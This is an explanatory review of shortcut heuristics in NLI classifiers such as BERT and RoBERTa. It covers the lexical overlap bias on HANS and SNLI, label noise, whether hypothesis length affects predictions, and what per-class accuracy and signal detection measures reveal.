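Every model that McCoy and colleagues tested failed on all three groups of examples, though they had reasons to expect a different weakness in each type of model. A model that ignores word order would seem prone to the lexical overlap heuristic, a sequential model to the subsequence heuristic, and a tree-based model to the constituent heuristic. But a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will also predict entailment wherever the two narrower heuristics do, so the shared failure is less surprising than it sounds.

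DA's failure on the lexical overlap group reveals little about what models learn from MNLI. DA has no access to word order, so it processes a sentence paired with its subject–object swap identically to a sentence paired with a copy of itself, which is an entailment. ESIM's result is more informative because ESIM processes words in order but scores almost the same as DA. Access to word order therefore did not lead ESIM to use it for inference.

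SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent groups. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which a model with built-in grammatical structure can pick up. The results only weakly support this reading. On the constituent group, SPINN rejected 11% of the non-entailment pairs but also 7% of the entailment pairs, a difference of 4 points. This difference was 0 for DA and ESIM and 14 points for BERT. SPINN also had the lowest accuracy on MNLI, so some of its advantage may come from a weaker tendency to predict entailment, regardless of the sentence.

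BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap, while no other model scored more than 2%. BERT had learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text before it was trained on MNLI, and the other three models had not, so the gap doesn't establish that its architecture is better suited to the task. A capacity for syntax also doesn't guarantee the right inference. Earlier tests had found that this version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

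Comparing the three groups within one model is also risky. BERT did worse on subsequences (4%) than on constituents (16%), although every constituent is a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sentences they chose for the subsequence group may be harder, or that BERT may follow the subsequence heuristic except on certain constituents. HANS does not provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

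### Ordinary pairs across the whole range of overlap

Every HANS pair has full overlap, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how much overlap it takes to trigger the bias. Rajaee and colleagues examined this with pairs written by people. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, three times each, and tested them on all of SNLI. (RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text.) They sorted the SNLI pairs into seven bins by lexical overlap and merged the neutral and contradiction labels into a single non-entailment label.

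| Lexical overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
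| 0 (none) | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

*Per-class accuracy on SNLI, averaged over three training runs*

At full overlap, the results look like those from HANS. BERT correctly classifies almost every entailment pair but only 13.3% of non-entailment pairs. In the next-lower overlap bin, its accuracy on non-entailment rises to 83.0%, while its accuracy on entailment falls by less than seven points. RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailment rises even more, from 17.6% to 92.7%.

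These two bins are often only one word apart. SNLI hypotheses average about eight tokens, and an eight-word hypothesis with one new word has an overlap of 7/8, or 0.88. With two new words, the overlap drops to 0.75 and the hypothesis leaves the bin.

Rajaee and colleagues' examples suggest why one word matters so much. "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" is paired with a non-entailment sentence that only replaces "men" with "women", and a classifier can get it right by comparing those two words. At full overlap, the hypothesis has no new word to compare. One premise describes a young lady giving an old man a hug, and the hypothesis says that "the young man" is giving the hug. The only clue is which adjective goes with which noun.

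Joshi and colleagues found a similar result on MNLI. On pairs where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, BERT-base scored 96.4% on entailment and 82.5% on non-entailment. These pairs included some with full overlap, but such pairs are a minority of high-overlap non-entailments, so the average can hide a severe failure on them. In one subset of MNLI that Rajaee and colleagues analysed, only 782 of the 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap had full overlap. A test that defines "high overlap" as anything above 80% will therefore mostly use pairs on which BERT has little entailment bias.

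These results also partly answer Joshi and colleagues' objection that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI. BERT fails at full overlap on photo captions too, so HANS's unusual templates cannot be the whole explanation. But a non-entailment pair with full overlap must depend on word order, grouping or something the hypothesis leaves out. A classifier that uses those clues poorly and defaults to predicting entailment would get the same scores as one that has learned to treat full overlap as proof of entailment.

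### Label noise in the full-overlap pairs

The 13.3% needs some caution because full-overlap non-entailment pairs are so rare that a few labelling mistakes can distort the score. SNLI has about 22 full-overlap entailments for each full-overlap non-entailment, by Gururangan and colleagues' figures. If annotators mislabelled just 2% of the true entailments, those pairs would make up nearly half of the full-overlap pairs labelled non-entailment. BERT's correct answers on them would then count as errors. Rajaee and colleagues themselves warn that SNLI has noisy examples, "especially in minority groups".

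Suppose half of the full-overlap non-entailment labels were wrong and BERT predicted entailment for all the mislabelled pairs. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled pairs would then be 13.3/50, or about 27%. This is close to the 29.3% that Rajaee and colleagues' BERT models scored on the non-entailment half of HANS, where templates determine the labels. RoBERTa's scores may also reflect label noise, since it did much worse on the SNLI pairs (17.6%) than on HANS (48.2%), even though the HANS sentences are less natural.

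However, label noise is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the top two bins. For BERT's true accuracy at full overlap to match the 83.0% in the next bin, about 84% of the full-overlap non-entailment labels would have to be wrong. The bias very likely exists on natural pairs, though its exact size is uncertain.

Studies differ on the number of such pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 261 in the MNLI training set. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 in the same data, and Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in a subset of only about 66,000 pairs. The counts probably differ because the studies treat punctuation, capital letters and contractions differently. Each count is tiny compared with the 393,000 training pairs, and scores on so small a group can change with the matching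 rule.

Checking the labels by hand would help, though an unexpected label isn't always a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators relabelled 500 MNLI pairs and explained each label, then judged whether the label and explanation made sense together. Standard automatic error-detection methods did significantly worse than people or GPT models, so an automatic filter probably wouldn't be enough to clean up these pairs.

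### Older models and near-copies

Before BERT, classifiers also had trouble with hypotheses that were near-copies of the premise. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in an SNLI premise. Of their 8,193 pairs, 7,164 were contradictions. Three models trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on the SNLI test set but only 51.9% to 65.6% on the new pairs, which people found easier than SNLI.

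| Example of replacement | Label | DA | ESIM | Residual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy → joyful | Entailment | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| red → blue | Contradiction | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Mexico → Peru | Contradiction | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| fifth → 16th | Contradiction | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% |

*Accuracy on all pairs with the same type of replacement*

Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models did so well on synonyms because of the high word overlap, not because they recognised the synonyms. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words, scored only 70.5% on the same pairs, despite doing far better overall (85.8%).

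Overlap cannot be the only influence, though, because replacing a colour leaves about as many shared words as replacing a country. Accuracy also depended heavily on which words were swapped. ESIM was right on 40.2% of test pairs when the SNLI training data had no contradiction with the same two words, and on 98.5% when it had at least 100. DA did worst when the two words had similar numerical representations, as countries or ordinal numbers tend to.

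These models may have treated a near-copy of the premise as an entailment unless they had learned that the replaced words conflict. If so, BERT's much better score just below full overlap may come partly from having learned more of these conflicts. The comparison is only suggestive because BERT was trained on different data and tested on different pairs. Some of the older models' errors may also have been neutral predictions, which would not indicate a bias toward entailment.

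### The reverse bias at low overlap

Below full overlap, the most persistent pattern in Rajaee and colleagues' results is a bias toward non-entailment. As overlap falls, BERT's accuracy drops from 92.9% to 55.5% on entailment and rises from 83.0% to 96.7% on non-entailment. The bias is already visible at overlaps between 0.4 and 0.6, where BERT is almost 18 points less accurate on entailment than on non-entailment, and it continues down to pairs with no shared words. The bias toward entailment is strong in only one of the seven overlap bins, which holds about 3% of SNLI pairs by Gururangan and colleagues' figures.

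A fall in accuracy on entailment doesn't prove bias by itself, because entailments with few shared words may simply be harder. For instance, to connect the poker caption with its paraphrase about a card game, a reader has to match almost every phrase to one with different wording. Non-entailments with few shared words are often easy, such as the one that pairs a woman sitting in a flowering tree with a hypothesis about beating eggs for breakfast.

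A better test of bias is whether BERT predicts entailment less often than entailment occurs. In the bin from 0 to 0.2, it accepts 55.5% of the entailments and wrongly accepts 3.3% of the other pairs. If a share *s* of the pairs in the bin are entailments, then

share that BERT labels entailment = 0.555*s* + 0.033(1 − *s*)

This is smaller than *s* whenever *s* is above about 0.07, which means BERT predicts entailment too rarely. If 20% of the pairs in this bin were entailments, for instance, BERT would predict entailment for about 14%. A share below about 7% would be surprising in a dataset where about a third of all pairs are entailments.

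Both models do slightly better on entailments with no shared words than on those in the bin with the next-lowest overlap. A typical example with no shared words is the premise "A couple sits in the grass" and the hypothesis "People are outside". SNLI workers wrote many general hypotheses like this, which may be easier to recognise as entailments than a long paraphrase that happens to share an "a" or a "the" with its premise.

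RoBERTa has a weaker reverse bias than BERT. Its accuracy on entailment is 13 points higher in the lowest bin with any shared words, and nearly 16 points higher when there are none. At full overlap, its accuracy on non-entailment is only about four points higher. A model can therefore improve more at one end of the overlap range than at the other. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so a better HANS score is not evidence that a model has become better at accepting paraphrases. A fact-checking system with the reverse bias would reject some true claims because they use different words from the source.

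## Does a short hypothesis by itself push a classifier towards entailment?

There is no good evidence that a short hypothesis by itself pushes a classifier towards entailment. Researchers have tested hypothesis length far less directly than lexical overlap, and most relevant experiments changed something else along with length. Rajaee and colleagues call overlap a well-studied shortcut, but mention sensitivity to hypothesis length only in a list of known biases. The available results suggest that any effect of length is small and that its direction depends on the training data.

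### Why short hypotheses more often have full overlap

Suppose that each word of a hypothesis has a 0.7 chance of occurring in the premise, independently of the other words. A hypothesis of n words has full overlap only if all n of them occur there, so

P(full overlap) = 0.7ⁿ

| Words in hypothesis | Chance of full overlap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 7 | 8% |
| 10 | 3% |

The average overlap is 0.7 at every hypothesis length, so comparing averages would miss the connection between length and overlap. That connection matters because the entailment bias of BERT and RoBERTa is concentrated at full overlap.

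Imagine a classifier that ignores length altogether. It wrongly predicts entailment for 87% of non-entailment pairs with full overlap, as BERT did on SNLI, and for 10% of all other non-entailment pairs (an invented round figure). With the probabilities above, its error rate would be

- three-word hypotheses: 0.34 × 0.87 + 0.66 × 0.10 ≈ 36%
- ten-word hypotheses: 0.03 × 0.87 + 0.97 × 0.10 ≈ 12%

Sorting these errors by length would show three times as many false entailments among the short hypotheses as among the long ones, even though the classifier did not use length in any prediction.

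Real words are not independent, and when a hypothesis is made by deleting words from the premise, its length and overlap are more closely related than in the formula. But overlap can also predict the label when hypotheses are not short. It did in the pairs that Vania and colleagues found with software, where the hypotheses tended to be longer than the ones crowd workers wrote.

A Basque dataset, *XNLIeu* (2024), partly separates hypothesis length from lexical overlap. In its translated portion, entailed hypotheses are the shortest on average and also overlap most with their premises. In its native Basque portion, entailed hypotheses are still the shortest, but contradictions overlap with their premises about as much as entailments do. If a classifier favoured entailment for short hypotheses in the native portion, it would be harder to attribute that preference to overlap.

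### How much length reveals about the label

A classifier can only learn a length shortcut if length helps to predict the label in its training data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, measured this for MNLI with a bias-only model, a weak classifier given only the suspected shortcut. Its inputs were the lengths of the premise and hypothesis, and the mean and difference of those lengths. It scored 41.3%, against 35.2% for always guessing the most common label. A RoBERTa model given the whole hypothesis but not the premise scored 60.4%. Length adds about 6 points over guessing, while the hypothesis's full text adds about 25, and some of those 6 points may come from the length of the premise.

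In SNLI, where short hypotheses are more often entailments than in MNLI, length still ranks below overlap. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, scored many simple features by how far they shift the label from an even three-way split:

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs with the feature, and p is the share of those pairs that have a given label. For entailment, the feature with the highest score is the prediction of a model given only the hypothesis (422), followed by overlap above 0.8 (123), full overlap (117), the word "outside" (102) and overlap above 0.9 (90). No length feature is in the top five.

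A feature can be informative and still miss this list, because z grows with the number of pairs as well as with the strength of the association. About half of the shortest SNLI hypotheses are entailments. At that rate (p = 0.5), a length feature would need to occur in about 65,000 of the 549,367 training pairs, or 12%, to reach a score of 90. After Wu, Gardner and colleagues filtered and supplemented the data to weaken such correlations, "fewer than five tokens" did appear among the top five features for entailment, with the same score as full overlap (17.4).

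### Adding words to the hypothesis or the premise

The best-known experiments on length come from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They added the phrase "and true is true" to MNLI sentences, which makes them longer without changing the correct label. They added it once to the end of each hypothesis in the "word overlap" test, and five times to the end of each premise in the "length mismatch" test. Annotators' labels still agreed with the original ones 91% of the time in the overlap test and 85% in the length test.

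The overlap test changes both the length of the hypothesis and its overlap with the premise. One of its premises is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the original hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". The test adds a strange phrase to the end of the hypothesis, which lengthens it from six words to ten and lowers its overlap from 0.50 to 0.33. If a classifier then stopped predicting entailment, the cause could be the added length, the lower overlap, or the strangeness of the phrase.

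The length test lengthens the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so the hypothesis becomes shorter relative to the premise while lexical overlap stays the same or rises slightly. Naik and colleagues describe both tests as lowering lexical similarity, which is true of Jaccard similarity but not of lexical overlap.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) later ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained model. The first six models in the table are the older ones that Naik and colleagues tested.

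| Model | Original MNLI pairs | Phrase added once to hypothesis | Phrase added five times to premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Chen et al. | 73.7% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 48.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| CBOW | 63.5% | 53.6% | 48.0% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 83.7% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 87.2% |
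| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 87.5% |

*Accuracy on MNLI development pairs from the same genres as the training data*

Longer premises made the older models much worse, but apparently not by making relatively short hypotheses look entailed. False neutral predictions made up 38.5% of the BiLSTM's errors on the original pairs and 75.9% in the length test. As a share of all pairs, they rose from about 11% to 38%, while all its other errors together fell from 18% to 12%, so any push towards entailment was probably small. The three pre-trained models lost only 2 to 2.5 points when the premise grew by 20 words.

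Adding the phrase to the hypothesis lowered the pre-trained models' accuracy by 18 to 26 points. To test whether length was responsible, Aspillaga and colleagues added the phrase one to five times. XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points with one copy, then rose with each further copy until it was almost back to its original level. The other two models behaved similarly. If longer hypotheses discouraged entailment, five copies should have lowered accuracy more than one did. Overlap doesn't explain the recovery either, because further copies add no new words and so leave the set-based measure unchanged. The models may have learned to ignore obvious repetition, so the result might not apply to natural long sentences, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong length rule.

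The direction of the errors fits both rules just as poorly. Under these rules, a model should predict entailment less often when the hypothesis is longer and overlaps less with the premise. In the overlap test, BERT and XLNet did mostly mistake entailment for neutral, but RoBERTa typically labelled neutral pairs as entailment.

Another result from Naik and colleagues suggests that which words were added to a hypothesis mattered more than how many. They retrained the BiLSTM on data that included hypotheses ending in "and false is not true". Its accuracy on test pairs with that ending rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its accuracy on unaltered pairs. The retrained model scored only 49.0% when the ending was "green is not red", which is about as long.

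### Training a model to ignore length

Liu and colleagues instead tried to remove the length cue in training, using their length-only classifier in two ways. The first method, reweighting, gives each training pair a weight of 1 − b, where b is the probability that the length-only classifier assigns to the correct label, so pairs whose labels are easy to predict from length count for less. The second method multiplies BERT's probabilities by those of the length-only classifier during training, so that BERT gains less from learning the same cue. They did the same with an overlap-based classifier.

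| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | Length mismatch test | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 82.2% | 63.8% |
| Reweighted against length | 80.3% | 82.6% | 56.9% |
| Product with length classifier | 80.9% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| Reweighted against overlap | 84.2% | 82.3% | 69.2% |
| Product with overlap classifier | 82.8% | 81.7% | 71.0% |

Training against length improved the length test score by at most half a point. There was little to correct, since standard BERT scored only 1.3 points lower on that test than on MNLI. Training against overlap, by contrast, raised the HANS score by 5 to 7 points.

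The drops in score from training against length are harder to explain. A classifier that is right only 41% of the time should rarely be confident, so most weights would be similar. For instance, a b of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.55, and a b of 0.25 gives 0.75. Such mild reweighting shouldn't lower the MNLI score by 3 points and the HANS score by 7. Some of the HANS drop may be due to chance, because HANS scores vary a good deal between training runs.

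These figures do not rule out a bias towards short hypotheses in standard BERT, because the length test pads only the premises.

### Why a length difference can point either way

Stronger evidence that models use length comes from a neighbouring task. In text matching, a model judges whether two texts mean the same thing, or whether a document is relevant to a query. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, measured the relative length difference between two texts as

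difference = |length of A − length of B| / length of the shorter text

They divided the test pairs from a Quora question dataset into four bands by this measure. In the band with the smallest length differences, 41% of the pairs were matches, compared with 24% in the band with the largest. They then removed pairs until matches made up 37% of every band. The accuracy of four models, including BERT, fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Across four datasets, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset did worse on test sets altered to weaken the length cue.

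On the balanced Quora questions, the models also found fewer of the true matches as the length difference grew. That could partly be because paraphrases of very different lengths are harder to recognise. But when Jiang and colleagues retrained BERT on balanced data, its accuracy on the balanced Quora test rose by 1.7 points, which suggests that the original training data contributed to the problem.

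Matching models thus treat a large length difference as evidence against a match, whereas in SNLI a hypothesis much shorter than its premise is more likely to be entailed. Extra material in either text counts against a match because two texts that mean the same should have the same content. An entailed hypothesis can omit most of its premise, so only extra material in the hypothesis counts against entailment.

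In the SNLI example about the dogs, "Two dogs are running through a field" has seven words and "There are animals outdoors" has four, a relative difference of 0.75. A matching model should call the pair a non-match, because the first sentence is much more specific. In NLI, the pair is an entailment when the longer sentence is the premise and neutral when it is the hypothesis. The relative difference is the same in both orders, so a classifier cannot use it to tell the two labels apart.

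If models learn whichever length pattern their training data contains, an NLI classifier could learn to associate entailment with long hypotheses as easily as with short ones. In *SEA-NLI*, entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest. The paper describes this as the usual pattern in earlier NLI datasets, but Gururangan and colleagues found the reverse in SNLI. A direct test would be to train the same classifier separately on data with short entailments and on data with long ones, then compare the two versions' predictions on a common test set. For language models, the question also applies to examples in a prompt, which *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies.

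### Short hypotheses in zero-shot classification

Zero-shot text classification sorts texts into categories without labelled examples of those categories. One common method uses a template to turn each category into a hypothesis, such as "It is related with sports" or "The people there need shelter", and an NLI model then estimates whether the text entails each hypothesis. If short hypotheses strongly favoured entailment, a model that can accept several categories for one text would accept far too many.

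Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, tested BERT models on texts about emergencies, with 11 categories such as food, shelter and evacuation, plus "none". Models trained on MNLI or on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset, accepted about one category per text, close to the correct average. A model trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, accepted at least six per text. The categories were turned into hypotheses the same way for all three models, so the difference must come from training, not hypothesis length.

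This is only indirect evidence about length. Some of the hypotheses used dictionary definitions instead of category names, so not all of them were short. Most probably also shared few words with the text, and a reverse overlap bias could have cancelled out any effect of length. A model can also accept the right number of categories but choose the wrong ones, and the MNLI model's weighted F1 on this dataset was 15.4, against 37.2 for the RTE model.

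Hypotheses of equal length can get very different entailment probabilities. For the text "make me a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4", the MNLI model gave "i want to book a restaurant" an entailment probability of 0.012. When Ma and colleagues replaced "restaurant" with "place", the probability rose to 0.918. Both hypotheses have six words and share only "a" with the text. The low probability for "restaurant" is defensible, since a party of four might want a hotel.

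The choice of template also affected accuracy, even when every hypothesis had four words. On film reviews, the MNLI model was right 67.5% of the time with "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible", 75.8% with "The movie is good" and "The movie is bad", and 78.3% with "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad".

In tasks where each text has exactly one category, the classifier picks the hypothesis with the highest entailment probability. A bias towards short hypotheses would not change this choice if it raised every probability equally, but it could when category names differ in length. For example, it would favour "It is related with sports" (five words) over "It is related with society or culture" (seven). Ma and colleagues did not test for this.

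Three methods of training against overlap raised the MNLI model's HANS score from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%, but they did not generally improve classification. The lack of improvement is unsurprising if the hypotheses used for classification seldom overlap fully with the text.

### A test that would separate length from overlap

No study seems to have held overlap fixed and reported how often a classifier predicts entailment for ordinary sentences at different hypothesis lengths. The nearest result is probably from the full-overlap comparison sentences that McCoy and colleagues used, where BERT was almost as accurate on long non-entailment pairs (26%) as on short ones (28%). But the premise and hypothesis grow longer together in these pairs.

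A decisive test would vary hypothesis length (short or long) and lexical overlap (low or full) independently, separately for each true label. For example, the following four hypotheses all reverse who phoned whom in the premise "Yesterday the doctor phoned the lawyer because the shop was shut", so none of them follows from it.

| Hypothesis | Words | Overlap | Overlap rule predicts | Length rule predicts |
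|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer phoned the doctor. | 5 | 1 | Entailment | Entailment |
| An attorney called a physician. | 5 | 0 | Non-entailment | Entailment |
| The lawyer phoned the doctor because the shop was shut. | 10 | 1 | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| An attorney called a physician since a store had closed. | 10 | 0 | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |

The second and third hypotheses are the informative ones because the two rules give different predictions for them. A classifier may have trouble with a particular word in any one set, so the test would need hundreds of sets with different vocabulary.

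Suppose a classifier predicted entailment for 85% of short hypotheses and 83% of long ones when overlap was full, and for 6% of short hypotheses and 4% of long ones when overlap was low (invented figures). Shortness would add 2 points at either level of overlap, while full overlap would add 79 points at either length. If shortness instead added 2 points at low overlap and 30 at full overlap, length would matter only in combination with overlap. Averaging over the two overlap levels would hide this.

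The entailment version restores the original roles, as in "The doctor phoned the lawyer" and "A physician called an attorney". This control is necessary because a classifier that rejects all the low-overlap hypotheses, including the entailed ones, may not have connected "physician" with "doctor". Its correct answers on the reversed sentences would then be little evidence that it had noticed the reversal. Contradictions with full overlap need a different premise, such as "The doctor, not the lawyer, phoned the judge". The hypothesis "The lawyer phoned the judge" uses only words from that premise and contradicts it.

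A partial version of this test could use existing data and would take less work. At the rate Gururangan and colleagues report, SNLI contains roughly 760 non-entailment pairs with full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues' models' predictions for these pairs could be sorted by hypothesis length, which would hold overlap at 1, but someone would first have to recheck the labels, which are noisy.

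## What do per-class accuracy and confidence show that overall accuracy hides?

Unlike overall accuracy, per-class accuracy shows which label a model wrongly predicts more often, and confidence shows how much probability it assigns to those wrong predictions. For instance, the BERT models that Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI scored 98.5% on the entailment pairs in HANS but 29.3% on the non-entailment pairs. Their overall accuracy of 63.9% would, on its own, look like weak but genuine ability.

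### Inside the 63.9%

At these rates, on 1,000 HANS pairs with 500 of each label, BERT would predict entailment for about 492 of the true entailments and 354 of the other pairs. Entailment would therefore make up 85% of its predictions, and only 58% of those entailment predictions would be right. BERT would predict non-entailment for only 154 of these full-overlap pairs, but 95% of those predictions would be right.

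Overall accuracy can also make very different models look alike. Rajaee and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the bias. Fine-tuning BERT for 20 passes through the training data instead of three gave 65.8% overall accuracy on HANS, and training it alongside a weaker model gave 66.9%. But the first model still scored 99.0% on entailment and 32.6% on non-entailment, while the second scored 71.6% and 62.2%.

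A falling overall score can be just as misleading. In another experiment, Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into a task of filling a blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no", which BERT can attempt without any NLI training. Before training, it scored 57.5% on entailment and 53.1% on non-entailment in HANS. With 128 training examples, it scored 99.9% and 0.1%. BERT had started to answer entailment almost every time, but overall accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 50.0%, which is also the accuracy expected from random guessing.

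A classifier that picks at random among entailment, neutral and contradiction is right on 33% of entailments and 67% of non-entailments, rather than 50% of each, because neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment. BERT's 29.3% on non-entailments is less than half the accuracy of random guessing.

Some studies report F1 for each label, which combines recall with precision (the share of a label's predictions that are correct). On HANS, a model that always answers entailment has 100% recall and 50% precision for that label, so its F1 for entailment looks respectable at 0.67, but its F1 for non-entailment is zero. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports zero recall on non-entailment for a bias-only model designed to capture overlap.

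### Human errors on HANS

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS. Each of 200 crowd workers judged 57 HANS pairs and 10 easy control pairs, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 105 workers who got any control wrong. The remaining 95 were right on 75% of entailment pairs and 77% of non-entailment pairs. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97% overall.

Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, on which the same population had scored 92% in an earlier study, but their errors were split almost evenly between the labels. Someone who followed the overlap rule would score 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment. If even a tenth of the workers had followed it, the rest would have had to average 72% on entailment and 86% on non-entailment to produce the observed scores, which would mean they favored non-entailment. Inattention is a simpler explanation.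 A worker who can solve 52% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would score 76% on both labels, close to the observed scores.

The screening could have produced this balance by removing people who followed the overlap rule, but it probably didn't. Five of the controls repeated the premise word for word, and five negated it, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". Someone following the strict overlap rule would get all ten right, because the negated hypotheses contain words that aren't in the premise. The screening would have removed people who always answered entailment.

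Balanced averages can hide a bias on particular sentence types. In an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. Errors in the other direction on different sentences could offset such mistakes in the average.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Splitting accuracy by label is not enough if a model predicts entailment too often at full overlap and too rarely at low overlap. The counts below are invented, but the error rates are similar to those of BERT on SNLI.

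| Overlap | True entailments | Of these, predicted entailment | True non-entailments | Of these, predicted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Low | 100 | 55 | 200 | 5 |
| All pairs | 150 | 105 | 250 | 45 |

The model predicts entailment 150 times, exactly as often as entailment occurs. Over all pairs, its accuracy is 70% on entailment and 82% on non-entailment, which does not show an entailment bias. But at full overlap it scores 100% on entailment and 20% on non-entailment, and at low overlap 55% and 97.5%. The model is biased toward entailment at full overlap and toward non-entailment at low overlap, and these biases are visible only when accuracy is broken down by both label and overlap.

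### A shifted threshold or an inability to tell the labels apart

Two faults could produce BERT's scores of 98.5% and 29.3%. BERT might give true entailments higher entailment probabilities than other pairs, but the threshold for predicting entailment might be too low. Raising the threshold would then fix many of its errors. Alternatively, BERT might give both kinds of pair similar probabilities, in which case changing the threshold would not help.

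Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse perception experiments, separates these faults with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true entailments that the model labels entailment. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-entailments that it labels entailment. From these come sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model's answers do not separate the two labels, and a higher d′ means they separate them better. A c of 0 means the answers lean towards neither label, and a negative c means they lean towards entailment.

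BERT's hit rate is 0.985, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.293 = 0.707, so

d′ = 2.17 − 0.54 ≈ 1.6

c = −½(2.17 + 0.54) ≈ −1.4

The d′ and c values here and in the table are calculated from the accuracies published by Rajaee and colleagues and by McCoy and colleagues, who do not report d′ or c themselves.

| Who judged HANS | Overall accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 63.9% | 0.985 | 0.707 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
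| RoBERTa, standard training | 73.3% | 0.985 | 0.518 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| BERT, trained alongside a weaker model | 66.9% | 0.716 | 0.378 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| BERT, 128 training examples | 50.0% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Crowd workers | 76% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

On these figures, standard BERT separates the labels about as well as the crowd workers do, and its lower accuracy comes from its bias towards entailment. With an ideal threshold, it would score about 79%. Training alongside a weaker model nearly removed the bias but also reduced d′, and the small rise in overall accuracy hides that drop. The problem with the model with 128 examples is instead that its answers do not separate the labels at all.

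However, the d′ values depend on three doubtful assumptions. One is that the model's internal scores for each label follow bell curves of equal width. This can't be tested with a single pair of rates, and it matters most when a rate is close to 100%. The hit rate of 98.5% varied by about 1.2 points between training runs. Lowering it to 97.3% gives a d′ of 1.4, and raising it to 99.7% gives 2.2. The criterion changes less, from −1.2 to −1.6.

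The calculation also treats 30 templates as one problem. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT correctly accepted 99% of pairs like "The president remembered that the actors performed" and "The actors performed". It wrongly accepted 78% of pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker". These rates give a d′ of about 1.6. For sentences with two nouns joined by "and", d′ is only about 0.5, and for passives BERT's answers do not separate the two classes at all. A new threshold might therefore improve accuracy on some constructions but not others.

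Averaging over training runs causes a similar problem. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that models with similar MNLI scores had accuracies from 5% to 55% on the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap group of HANS. With the hit rate held fixed, that range alone changes d′ by about 1.8, more than the 1.6 calculated for the average BERT. McCoy and colleagues' BERT was right on about 98% of entailments and 12% of non-entailments, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −1.6. Both studies therefore show a strong bias towards entailment, but their estimates of how well BERT separates the labels differ.

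Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by using the entailment probability for each pair. They could gradually raise the threshold, separately for each template and training run, and record H and F at each threshold.

### Confidence at different levels of overlap

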